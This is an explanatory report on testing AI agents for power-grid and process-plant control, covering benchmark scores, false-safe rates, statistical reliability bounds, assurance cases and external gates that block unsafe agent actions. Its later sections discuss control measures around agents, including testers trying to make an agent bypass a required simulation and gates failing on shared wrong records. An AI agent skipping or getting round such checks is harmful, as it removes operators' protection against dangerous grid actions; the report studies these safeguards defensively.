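The other models failed in different ways. Qwen3.5 got exactly the same results as the script that estimates flows, apparently because it used the same method. Command-R found 13% of the worst pairs but submitted a report for only one of the eight versions, so almost none of those pairs counted. Mistral-Nemo stopped early, after 28 checks on average.

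The severity column is less useful to an operator than it seems, because many pairs are nearly as bad as the worst one. Even random checks reach 93% of the worst severity. Only one script, and none of the language models, tried to reduce the damage. The script's adjustments lowered the average severity of the 20 worst pairs by 7.7%.

GPT-5.5 did far better on other grid tasks. In *Power Systems Agent Benchmark*, Trashchenkov (2026) gave it one new case from each of 41 kinds of problem, such as calculating fault currents and setting protective relays, and all 41 answers met the engineering constraints. In *PowerAgentBench-Dyn*, Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues (2026) asked it to pick the three most dangerous of ten short circuits, simulate them and test countermeasures. It completed this procedure within the rules in all ten runs, but that measure doesn't require picking the right three. An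 operator who saw only these two results might well trust GPT-5.5 to search for dangerous outages.

### The false-safe rate

Recall of the 20 worst pairs takes no account of other dangerous ones. Mylonas and colleagues therefore define a false-safe rate as well. They treat the most severe 5% of pairs as dangerous, which makes 52 of the 1,035. The false-safe rate is the share of these 52 that is missing from the part of the report the agent checked. If S is the set of dangerous pairs, then:

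false-safe rate = |S \ (D ∩ V)| / |S|

A severity-weighted version divides the total severity of the missed pairs by that of all dangerous pairs. Suppose a grid has three dangerous pairs with severities of 12, 5 and 3. An agent that misses only the first has a false-safe rate of 1/3 and a weighted score of 12/20 = 0.60. An agent that misses only the last has the same false-safe rate but a weighted score of 3/20 = 0.15.

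The trial's design makes the false-safe rate hard to use. An agent can report only 20 pairs, but 52 are dangerous, so it must leave out at least 32. Even a perfect agent that checked all 1,035 pairs would therefore have a false-safe rate of 32/52, or about 0.62.

The results tables do not include the false-safe rate, but the recall figures give a range for it. GPT-5.5 reported an average of six of the 20 worst pairs, all of which are among the 52 dangerous pairs. The rest of its list could have contained zero to 14 more dangerous pairs, so its average false-safe rate was between 0.62 and 0.88. The range for the best script is 0.62 to 0.80. Because the ranges overlap, readers cannot tell from the published figures which left out more dangerous pairs.

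An operator could remove the floor by letting the agent report every pair it finds dangerous. A budget of 80 checks is enough to cover all 52 dangerous pairs if the agent chooses well. The operator should also define a dangerous pair as one whose loss would breach a limit, since that is what matters on a real grid. The current definition, the most severe 5%, always gives 52 pairs, whether or not losing them would overload anything. The benchmark's general rules allow either definition.

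The formula also raises the false-safe rate both when an agent leaves out a dangerous pair and when it correctly reports one without checking it, even though in the second case the engineer has received the warning. Penalizing the unchecked report is fair, but that failure is much less serious than leaving the pair out, so an operator should count the two separately.

The simulation checks only for overloads and isolated areas. It ignores voltage, so a pair that looks harmless in the benchmark could still cause a voltage collapse. The researchers warn that the simulation does not replace a full security analysis.

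### Recovering from faults in a process plant

Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, tested agents on fault-tolerant control, which means keeping a process running safely after equipment fails. They simulated two plants, one that moves liquids between four tanks in a fixed sequence and one that is a stirred chemical reactor that needs cooling.

When a fault occurs, a planning agent chooses which operating state the plant should move to. An action agent then chooses which pumps and valves to switch, or which settings to change. A simulator tests the proposal, and fixed rules accept or reject it before it can reach the plant. After a rejection, the agents try again with feedback. If they run out of attempts, a fixed safety program takes over.

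The researchers ran each fault ten times with each of two small OpenAI models, both well behind the current ones. The table shows how many runs succeeded.

| Plant and fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks: failed pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Tanks: weakened pump | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Tanks: blockage | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Tanks: faulty sensor | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Tanks: leak | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
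| Reactor: fouling that reduces cooling | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Reactor: weakened pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

For the tanks, these add up to 50 of 50 for GPT-4.1-mini and 41 of 50 for GPT-4o-mini. The published totals are 60 of 60 and 51 of 60, which may include ten runs without a fault. For the reactor, the totals are 28 of 30 and 23 of 30.

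The study scores plans and actions separately, which helps locate the errors. With the weakened pump, GPT-4o-mini switched on all the equipment it needed but also the main pump, which it should have left off. Of the 184 activations it ordered in those runs, 71 were wrong. With the faulty sensor, only 65% of its plans were correct, and it carried out the wrong ones without error. If the software let the action agent use only the equipment in the plan, the first problem might go away, but the second would remain.

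Another measure, the recovery rate, is the share of runs with at least one rejected proposal that went on to succeed. GPT-4o-mini recovered in every such run with a leak or a blockage, in a third of those with the faulty sensor and in none of those with the stuck cooling valve. Allowing more attempts helps an agent that makes occasional mistakes, but not one that keeps repeating the same mistake.

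The success rate in the reactor tests does not separate danger from lost production. The researchers counted a run as a failure if the safety program took over, even if the plant was still running, so GPT-4o-mini's seven failures might have reduced production somewhat without endangering anyone. In one successful run with fouling, the agents kept the temperature safe by feeding the reactor more slowly, which also reduced its output. A plant manager would want separate figures for lost production, how often the safety program takes over and how often a harmful action gets past the checks.

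The agents typically took two to three seconds to make a decision. A whole run took 33 to 41 seconds on average with the tanks and 43 to 52 seconds with the reactor. The researchers consider the agents fast enough for slow processes but not for systems that must respond in milliseconds. Each tank run used about 56,000 to 59,000 tokens, the fragments of text that model providers charge for.

### Efficiency where errors are costly

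Developers often report efficiency as an average. *Grid-Mind* (2026) gives a mean of 15.89 seconds and $0.0020 per scenario for an agent that assesses new connections to a grid. A control room cannot use a late answer, so the operator needs to compare the slowest responses with the time available.

A model's slowest responses can take far longer than its median response. de Curtò and de Zarzà timed Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, while it wrote plans on a shared server. Half of its responses took less than 2.46 seconds, but one in twenty took about 24 seconds or longer. The median is comfortably within a four-second deadline, but at 200 recommendations a day, about ten would take 24 seconds or more. That estimate is rough because it is based on only about three slow responses out of 60. Queues on the server may have caused much of the delay, but the operator has to wait either way. Akinpelu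 and colleagues left response times out of their scores because network delays are not a property of the model. That makes sense for comparing models, but not for choosing a system that has to meet a deadline.

A tight deadline can also lead to worse decisions. In the simulation with 40 customers, lower scores are better, and the score is:

energy over the line's limit (kWh) + 4,000 × voltage shortfall + 0.25 × energy customers gave up (kWh)

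With four seconds for each decision, the agent had time to compare two candidate plans and averaged 1,258. With two seconds, it had to use a simpler method and averaged 1,485, 18% worse. When the agent was not required to pick a method that fitted the deadline, it chose a slower one and was late nine times in each simulated day. The researchers assigned these planning times to the methods instead of measuring them, so the 18% only illustrates the trade-off between planning time and performance.

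The last term of the score penalizes needless interventions, so an agent that asked everybody to cut back at the slightest doubt would avoid overloads but get a lower score. Real operations need a similar penalty for every line an agent switches off unnecessarily and every harmless request it sends for further study.

Counting needless interventions requires a comparison with what would have happened without them. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of agents that run networks and computer systems, suggest replaying each situation without the agent's action. They also give a hypothetical test with 40 network changes, half of them harmful. An agent that reverses 18 of the harmful changes and two of the harmless ones has caught 90% of the harmful changes and needlessly reversed 10% of the others. Both rates are needed, because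 the overall reversal rate of 50% doesn't show whether the agent reversed the right changes.

Running fewer checks per decision also lowers accuracy. In PowerAgentBench-SS, an agent that picks pairs at random finds about 8% of the worst ones with 80 checks and would find about 4% with 40. Matching GPT-5.5's recall of 30% would take about 310 random checks, and matching the best script's 52% would take about 540. Only checking all 1,035 pairs is certain to find all the worst ones, and an operator should do that on such a small grid. Limiting the number of checks makes sense when there are millions of pairs or when each simulation takes minutes.

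Using fewer checks does not in itself make an agent efficient. Mistral-Nemo, for example, used about a third of its budget and found almost nothing. Bilal and colleagues count lower resource use as an improvement only between agents that succeed equally often, and they do not let it or accuracy offset a safety violation.

Computing is usually the smallest of these costs. In the test by Akinpelu and colleagues, the average cost per question ranged from $0.01 for GPT-5-mini to $0.86 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and cost $0.23. At 200 decisions a day, the daily cost would range from $2 to $172. An hour of an engineer's time on needless studies could cost more than a day's use of the cheaper models, and a blackout would cost far more than any of the models. Extra checks that prevent even a few serious errors are generally worth paying for, as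 long as the answer still arrives in time.

### Comparing and reusing the scores

Defenders of general benchmarks can reply that a score tied to one plant is of little use to anyone else. If every operator defines failure differently, nobody can compare one vendor's 98% at a refinery with another's 95% on a railway, and each operator has to pay for its own tests. Bilal and colleagues partly concede this, saying that three leading benchmarks for network and cloud agents "do not support a single leaderboard" because their tasks and tools differ.

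A private test may also contain mistakes that nobody notices. Trashchenkov asked three agents to locate a fault on a network. All three gave the same correct answer, but the evaluator rejected it. The evaluator's code modelled the fault indicators incorrectly, and the benchmark's reference solution contained the same error because it used the same code. The error was found only because three different agents disagreed with the evaluator. A plant that tested only one vendor's agent might have concluded that the agent was wrong.

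Operators can avoid some of these problems by sharing the format of a test without sharing its contents. In Trashchenkov's benchmark, the agent reads each task from a file with a fixed structure and writes its answer to another file. Any agent that can read and write these files can take any operator's test in this format, and the operator can replace a simple evaluator with a full simulator without rewriting the tasks. Zhang and colleagues likewise fix the grid model, the permitted actions and the scoring so that developers can compare different agents under the same conditions. Formulas such as evidence-backed recall work on any network whose operator can simulate the outages.

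The scores themselves transfer much less well. Trashchenkov ran the same models with two different scaffolds, and GLM-4.6's average score fell from 0.78 with one to 0.44 with the other. A different plant could easily change scores as much. By this standard, even PowerAgentBench-SS is a general benchmark for any operator whose network differs from its 39-node grid. An operator could reasonably use it to shorten a list of vendors, but should then test the remaining vendors' agents on a model of its own network, with its own limits and deadlines.

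## The view that testing alone cannot show very low error rates

Many specialists in software reliability think that no practical number of test cases can show the low error rates that critical infrastructure demands. The argument goes back to two papers from 1993. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli worked out how long it would take to test the software that controls an aircraft, and concluded that it would take too long to be practical. Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion for critical software in general in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

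Neither paper argues that software cannot be reliable. Telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Littlewood and Strigini argue that nobody could have established this before the switches had been in service for a long time. An operator deciding whether to let an agent approve line outages needs to know how reliable the agent is before it goes into service.

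### The zero-failure bound

Suppose that an agent has an unknown chance p of failing each test, and that the tests are independent. The chance that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate makes a clean record unlikely, so a clean record is evidence against a high failure rate. The usual convention is to rule out any value of p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest value that remains is the zero-failure bound:

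(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. The bound is 1% after 300 clean tests and one in 10,000 after 30,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 is replaced by 4.6, so *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives about 46,000 as the number of clean tests needed to show a failure rate of at most one in 10,000.

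The bound is an upper limit on the error rate, not an estimate of it. An agent that passes all 30,000 tests may have an error rate far below one in 10,000. The operator knows only that an agent with an error rate of one in 10,000 would have had a one in 20 chance of passing them all.

Only tests in which the failure could have happened count towards n. If only two of the control-room agent's 200 daily requests are dangerous to approve, the other 198 provide no evidence of how often it approves a dangerous one. Real emergencies are even rarer. The table shows how long an operator would have to wait for enough cases, assuming 20 emergencies a year.

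| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Any request (200 a day) | Dangerous requests (2 a day) | Emergencies (20 a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1.5 days | 150 days | 15 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15 days | 4 years | 150 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 150 days | 41 years | 1,500 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 41 years | 4,100 years | 150,000 years |

For a system that runs continuously, evaluators count hours instead of tests. Showing that it fails less than once in a billion hours, the aviation target, takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli used a stricter target, a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that a system just meeting this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first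 failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

### Testing faster than real time

Butler and Finelli allow one exception. If a system makes decisions slowly in service but can make them quickly in a test, engineers may be able to show a very low failure rate in a reasonable time. They set this case aside because aircraft controls handle ten or more inputs a second, with no idle time between them that a test could cut out.

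An agent that reviews outage requests is fast enough to test on a large scale. CAISO's system processes 500 requests in eight minutes, and at that speed 30,000 tests would take eight hours. If every error were dangerous, showing that the control-room agent meets SIL 1 would require 2.5 million tests, which would take about four weeks. Cost need not be an obstacle either. At the $0.01 to $0.86 per question that Akinpelu and colleagues recorded, 2.5 million tests would cost between $25,000 and about $2 million.

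The difficulty is finding 2.5 million realistic requests and knowing the right answer to each. At 200 a day, RC West would take 34 years to receive that many. Butler and Finelli had already noticed that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their own earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini agree that cheap computing has made very large simulated tests feasible. They think the main doubt is now whether the simulation and the marking are trustworthy.

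### Extrapolation, voting and good practice

Developers repair faults as they find them, so one way to predict a program's failure rate is to extend its downward trend. Butler and Finelli did this with the records of a real program, whose chance of failing on a given input was 98% after one repair and 0.08% after six. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

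Littlewood and Strigini found a similar pattern in a military-style command and control system. Its average time between failures rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 seconds, while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Faults that often cause failures are found early, leaving many that each cause failures only rarely. In some large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each cause an error only about once in 5,000 years.

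Another idea is to have several teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli point out, however, that independence must also be shown. Showing by testing that two versions almost never fail together would take as long as testing the whole system. An operator who has three agents vote on each outage request faces the same problem, particularly if all three use the same language model.

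A developer's good record also does little to show that a new system has a very low error rate. If a development method has produced n systems and all of them succeeded, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2), given no other information. After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next system misses its target. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the first ten systems are known to have met their targets.

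They give a similar rule for a single system. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees the system run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. Anyone who expects a million failure-free hours after such a test must have already believed that before the test.

In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini denied having set a fixed limit on the reliability that anyone can credibly claim, although other writers often credit them with one, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system, the evidence available and how much testing the owner can pay for. They still thought that some requirements were well beyond it and that the gap was growing. The protection system of a planned British reactor was supposed to fail on no more than one demand in a billion, compared with one in ten million for a reactor designed 20 years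 earlier.

### When the agent fails a test

If the agent fails once in n tests, the upper limit on its error rate is the value of p at which one failure or none would occur 5% of the time, which is about 4.7/n. One failure in 30,000 tests therefore gives an upper limit of 1.6 errors in 10,000, and lowering that limit to one in 10,000 would take about 47,000 tests in total, with no second failure. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) gives exact figures for a much looser target, a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. Meeting it takes 45 tests with no failures, 77 with one or 105 with two.

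The operator should set the rules for passing before testing starts. Suppose it plans 30,000 tests but extends them to 47,000 if there is one failure. An agent with an error rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 decisions can then pass with no failures in 30,000 tests or one in 47,000, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to nearly 8%.

In practice, developers will want to repair the fault, which requires far more than 17,000 extra tests. A repair can introduce a worse fault, so Littlewood recommends treating the repaired program as new and counting only the tests it has passed since the repair. If an agent fails on test 29,000 and its developers rewrite its instructions, the count goes back to zero.

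A test that allows no failures also rejects many good agents. An agent that errs once in 30,000 decisions has a third of the error rate allowed by a target of one in 10,000, but it has only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 tests without an error. To have a 90% chance, an agent would have to err less than once in about 285,000 decisions.

### Assumptions that agents strain

The bound is valid only if the tests are independent and representative of real use, and if the system stays the same. All three assumptions are doubtful for AI agents.

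*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (LaVoie, Andujar Lugo and colleagues, 2026) shows how independence can fail. The system it presents turns plain-English descriptions into SysML v2, a formal language for engineering designs. A language model writes a design, a commercial checking tool lists the errors, and the model tries again until the tool finds none. The researchers ran 151 descriptions through each of four models. All 604 cases ended in an accepted design, and they calculate with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.495%.

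The arithmetic is correct, but the 604 cases are 151 descriptions, each used four times. A description confusing enough to make one model fail would probably give the others trouble too. Counting the four attempts at each description as one test would give a bound of about 2%.

The 0.495% bound describes the models and the checker working together, since only 51% of the first attempts passed. The checker tests whether a design follows the rules of the language, not whether it matches the description. LaVoie and colleagues state this limit clearly, and they restrict the bound to descriptions like those in their test. The chance of getting the wrong design could therefore be much higher than 0.495%.

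In a control room, one misreading of the network can spoil many of a day's recommendations, as in the ice-storm example, so it is more cautious to count days than requests. Counted this way, 150 days without an error show only that the agent has a bad day at most about 2% of the time, or about seven days a year.

Reliability also depends on the setting. GS and colleagues tested controllers that had learned by trial and error to steer simulated robots, running each one 10,000 times in each set of conditions. These controllers contain no language model, but the same statistics apply. One controller failed to reach its goal safely in 2.9% of runs, with an upper limit of 3.3%, which was within the 5% the researchers allowed. When they added random noise to its sensor readings, scaled to 5% of each sensor's range, it failed in 39% of runs. A million more runs without noise would have made the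 first estimate more precise but would not have revealed the higher failure rate with noise. An agent that reads engineers' free-text notes can encounter a far greater variety of changes than added sensor noise.

The assumption that the system stays unchanged may be the hardest to meet. *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report by the US National Research Council, states that a "modified system is a new system" because a local change can affect unmodified parts. For an agent, a modification could be a new version of the language model, a reworded instruction, an extra tool or a change in the agent's own notes. If a vendor replaces the model every six months, a test that relies on 150 days of live requests will be out of date about a month after it ends.

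Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), add that the marking must be perfect. An LLM judge that misses one failure in ten at random does little harm, since the bound rises only from 3/n to 3.3/n. A judge that always misses a certain kind of failure is much worse, because a clean record then provides no evidence about that kind.

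### Assurance cases and evidence from design

Where testing is not enough, the National Research Council recommends a dependability case, which many engineers now call an assurance case. This is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer specifies which properties matter, how reliably each must hold and what conditions the system's surroundings must meet for the claim to be true. The developer then gives evidence for each step of the argument, and outsiders check whether the conclusion follows.

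Different properties of the same system can require very different levels of reliability. In the committee's example, a railway signal might be allowed to wrongly show "stop" once in 10,000 hours, because this only delays trains, but it should wrongly show "go" no more than once in 100 million hours.

For the control-room agent, the central claim might be that the agent never recommends an outage that would leave the grid unable to survive one further fault. The supporting argument could be that every recommendation to approve an outage goes through a simulation of such faults, that the agent cannot skip this step, and that the simulated network matches the real one. Engineers can inspect the code that enforces the simulation and compare the network model with measurements. Testers can then target specific parts of this argument, for example by trying to make the agent bypass the simulation.

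Most of this argument is about parts of the system other than the language model, because language models are very large and hard to inspect. The committee expects that it will be practical for engineers to produce compelling evidence only for small components, so each critical property should depend on one or a few of them.

The committee considers testing indispensable, even for a program proved correct. But it rejects the idea that following a prescribed development process is enough. Some standards imply that the right process brings the failure rate below one per billion hours, a claim the committee says has "no scientific basis".

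Evidence about a system's design can sometimes support a lower error rate than testing alone could. Littlewood describes a complex main system with a backup simple enough that it may contain no faults at all. Suppose tests show that the main system fails on at most one demand in 10,000, and experts put the chance of any fault in the backup at 1%. If the main system's failures are independent of faults in the backup, both systems will fail together on at most one demand in a million. Showing that by testing alone would take three million demands without a failure. The calculation doesn't hold if the two systems share a weakness, such as relying on the same wrong data.

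### Conservative Bayesian reasoning

An assurance case usually leaves experts with a degree of belief. Bishop and colleagues worked out how to combine that belief with a clean test record without claiming too much. Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a system's probability of failure on demand is at most 0.0005, and will not say anything more detailed. Conservative Bayesian reasoning fills in the rest as pessimistically as possible. It assumes that the probability is exactly 0.0005 if the expert is right, and that the system fails every time if the expert is wrong. If y is the claimed limit and x is the expert's doubt, the chance of failure on the next demand is at most:

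x + y − xy = 0.01 + 0.0005 − 0.000005 = 0.010495

This is about one in 95, twenty times worse than the claim, mostly because of the 1% doubt. To justify a figure of one in 1,000 by belief alone, the expert would need to be 99.91% confident that the true figure was below one in 10,000.

Failure-free tests quickly lower the worst-case chance of failure, because a system that always fails cannot pass even one. After 50 demands without a failure, the worst remaining possibility is a system that fails on about 2% of demands, and the tests have made that less likely too. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most 0.000573, close to the original claim.

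This result is below the zero-failure bound mainly because of the expert's belief. Without that belief, 50 clean demands give an upper limit of 5.8%, a hundred times higher. The result also can't fall below 0.0005, however many clean demands follow, unless the expert gives some probability to the system having no faults at all. An expert could defend doing so for a short program with a mathematical proof, but it would be hard to defend for an agent built on a language model.

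It is also unclear who could honestly claim to be 99% confident in such an agent. The licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, shows how hard this is even for ordinary software. Engineers extensively analysed the program that shuts down the reactor, which had about 100,000 lines of code. It was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but the experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. They reassessed the safety of the whole plant and found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because a simpler, hard-wired system backed up the software. The regulators accepted that figure.

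The software underwent large statistical tests only after the licence was granted. Bishop and colleagues report that these tests supported a failure rate of one in 1,000, while Littlewood describes a test large enough to support a rate of one in 10,000. At either rate, the plant's safety did not depend on nearly perfect software.

### The case for modest numbers

Some engineers cite the 1993 papers to argue that, since nobody can demonstrate a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours, standards are right to ask for good practice and leave the numbers out. Littlewood and Strigini reject this use of their work. They argue that leaving the uncertainty unstated does not remove it, and that people who disagree about which practices are safest can settle the argument only by asking which would lead to fewer accidents.

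Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, makes a more practical case in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. He imagines a system in which a program and a mechanical device back each other up, alongside a third part with no backup. The mechanical device fails once in 100 uses and the third part once in 100,000. Engineers who assume that the program practically never fails will see the third part as the main danger and spend their money on improving it. But if the program also fails once in 100 uses, the program and the device will fail together about once in 10,000 uses, ten times as often as the third part. An estimate of the program's failure rate that is right to within a factor of ten is enough to avoid this mistake.

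Ashmore also shows that ordinary control software can be much easier to test than the aircraft examples suggest. His team's set-up ran 320 cases per second on each processor core. At that rate, a 32-core computer could test every combination of inputs to a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three on-off switches, about 134 million in all, within a day. No statistical bound is needed because no inputs are left untested. He accepts that this will not work for all software, and it clearly won't work for an agent that reads free text.

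Testing can still show whether an agent meets a modest target. An operator with a good simulator could generate 3,000 varied and dangerous outage requests, check the agent's answers by calculation, and find out whether it misses fewer than one in 1,000. The result would hold only for similar requests and for that version of the agent. But the operator could then use one in 1,000 in its risk calculations, where it might otherwise have used zero, and see whether the rest of the control room could cope with that error rate.

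## The view that safety should come from checks around the agent

An operator can tolerate an unreliable agent if something else reliably stops its mistakes from taking effect. Engineers who favour this approach let the agent propose actions, but a gate outside the agent allows or blocks each one. While the agent has to interpret free text and choose among thousands of possible actions, the gate only has to check a narrow condition, such as whether an outage would overload a line. Its program can therefore be short enough for engineers to test thoroughly and perhaps prove correct.

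Only some of an agent's actions need a check. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, distinguish tools that only fetch or calculate information from tools that change something, for example by sending a control command or submitting a market bid. They want simulation, rule checks or human approval before an agent uses the second kind.

### Gates, interlocks and fallback controllers

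Industry has long used interlocks, which prevent an action while a certain condition holds. For example, an interlock keeps an earthing switch from closing while the line is live. An interlock applies a fixed rule to the present state of the equipment, but a gate for a grid agent usually has to simulate the state of the network after the action and compare it with the operating limits.

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes a control-room agent of this kind. The language model can submit requests only as data, never as code that runs directly, and a separate software layer decides whether to carry them out. That layer also copies the figures shown to the operator straight from the simulation results, so the language model cannot misquote them.

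After a gate blocks an action, the system may still need a different one. An overheating reactor, for example, still needs to be cooled. Engineers therefore often add a fallback controller, a simple program that takes over when the main one fails. In the simplex architecture, a sophisticated controller runs the system as long as a verified monitor detects that the system is within safe limits, and a simpler controller takes over otherwise. The fixed safety program in Vyas and colleagues' simulated plants was a fallback controller.

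### Scoring the agent and the gate together

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) measures both ways a gate can fail, using the share of unsafe requests that the gate approves and the share of safe requests that it rejects.

The operator also needs to know how much delay the checks add. The check itself may take less than a millisecond, but every rejection makes the agent try again. Rojas and colleagues therefore measure the time to a verified answer, which is the total time taken by the language model, the tools and the checks over all attempts.

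Suppose that the hypothetical control-room agent now carries out its own decisions, and that two of its 200 proposals a day are unsafe. That makes 730 unsafe proposals a year. If a gate misses 1% of them, and its misses are unrelated to the causes of the agent's mistakes, the agent will still take about seven harmful actions a year.

The gate makes this figure much easier to support with tests. Seven harmful actions in 73,000 decisions is about one in 10,000, and showing that rate for the agent and gate as a single system would take 30,000 tests without a failure. Showing that the gate misses at most 1% of unsafe proposals takes only 300 tests without a failure, and a modest trial of the agent would show how often it makes unsafe proposals. However, the 300 test proposals must resemble the agent's own mistakes. If the agent improves until it fails only on the most confusing cases, the gate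 may miss more than 1% of the remaining unsafe proposals.

The calculation also changes if the gate and the agent use the same wrong data. Suppose that 5% of the unsafe proposals rest on a wrong record that the gate also uses, and that it passes all of these. The number of harmful actions a year is then:

730 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 43

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which two safeguards fail together because they share a fault or a source of information. It accounts for about 36 of the 43 harmful actions. Even a gate that made no other mistakes would let those 36 through, so the operator would gain far more from correcting its records than from improving the gate's program. To meet SIL 1, which allows about one dangerous failure in 11 years, the gate could miss no more than about one unsafe proposal in 8,300 from all causes.

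### When the gate uses the wrong records

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) tests a gate on a simulated power grid with 14 nodes connected by 20 lines and transformers. The gate simulates each proposed action and blocks it if the result would split the grid, overload a line, push a generator past its limits or disconnect too many customers. A random source produced the proposals, so the results apply only to the gate, not to any language model.

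In 1,000 trials with accurate records, the source proposed 461 unsafe actions. The gate blocked all of them and no safe ones, and half of its checks took less than 0.18 milliseconds. Rafy warns that the blocking results show only that the gate follows its own rule, because its checks and the ground truth relied on the same model of the grid.

Rafy then tested the gate with two kinds of wrong information. In one test, every line could safely carry less power than its recorded rating. In the other, each measurement of customers' demand was off by a random amount, up to a set limit in either direction. The table shows the share of unsafe actions that the gate let through.

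| Size of error | Line ratings too high | Demand measurements wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 10.2% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 16.9% | 4.0% |
| 20% | 30.1% | 5.6% |

Errors in demand did less damage than overstated ratings because some were too high and others too low, so they partly cancelled out, while overstated ratings all err in the same direction. If the control room's gate missed 30% of unsafe proposals, about 220 harmful actions a year would get through instead of seven.

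The gate blocked no safe actions in either test. This was almost inevitable with overstated ratings, which can only make a gate more lenient. An operator could subtract a safety margin from every rating, as Rafy suggests, but the gate would then block some safe actions whenever the records were correct.

Xia measured that trade-off on a simulated local network with 26 solar installations. Each request would let a few of them export more power, which raises the voltage nearby. A request is unsafe if it would push the voltage anywhere on the network more than 5% above its nominal level. Xia chose requests that would bring the voltage close to this limit.

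The basic gate checks the incoming measurements for inconsistencies and then simulates the request. With correct records, it approved 3% of unsafe requests and rejected 3% of safe ones. Xia then introduced one error at a time into the records. In some cases, a solar installation was on a different phase (one of the network's three live conductors) from the one recorded, or a line's impedance was 60% higher than recorded. In others, an installation's automatic voltage control was off but recorded as on, or a voltage regulator's setting was one step higher than reported.

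Xia compared three remedies. The first was a safety margin below the voltage limit. The second added the predicted rise to the voltage measured by up to four customers' electricity meters, whose readings reach the operator separately from the other data. The third was a trial step, in which the gate carries out a quarter or half of the request and compares the actual rise with the predicted one.

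| Gate | Unsafe approved: wrong phase | Unsafe approved: wrong impedance | Unsafe approved: voltage control off | Unsafe approved: wrong regulator setting | Safe rejected, correct records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 42% | 24% | 12% | 14% | 3% |
| With 0.5% margin | 13% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 51% |
| With 1% margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| With meter readings | 28% | 12% | 3% | 1% | 21% |
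| With trial step | 21% | 23% | 12% | 14% | 3% |
| With readings and trial step | 12% | 10% | 3% | 1% | 22% |

The phase errors show how hard it is to find independent information. The meter readings came through a separate channel, but the operator still had to look up which phase each meter was on, and the meters had the same wrong labels. The trial step helped because it tested the prediction against the network itself.

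Xia considers margins too restrictive because they reject so many safe requests. That result depends heavily on the design of the test, in which every safe request was within 1% of the limit. A 0.5% margin would reject far fewer on a network where most requests are far from the limit. In the test, that margin also stopped at least as many unsafe requests as the readings and trial step combined for three of the four errors, and almost as many for the fourth. For accidental errors of this size, a margin may well be the less burdensome remedy.

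Larger errors were easier to notice. When the records gave the wrong position for a switch, the basic gate's test for inconsistent data stopped every request, safe or unsafe, and would have kept doing so until someone corrected the record.

Xia also gave two language models the gate with readings and trial step as a tool. The models needed its approval to act in some runs but not in others. Under phase errors, Claude Haiku 5.5 caused a voltage violation in 9 of 50 unsafe cases when the gate was optional and 11 of 50 when it was compulsory. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused one in 10 cases when it was optional and 13 when it was compulsory. Making the gate compulsory changed little because the models nearly always used it even when it was optional. Almost all the violations came from actions that the gate had approved.

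### Programs that failed together

Two safeguards can also share a fault even when they share no data. Butler and Finelli objected to voting between several versions of a program because nobody could assume the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had tested that assumption in 1984.

Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same program, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the task with one another. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared the answers with those of a well-tested reference program.

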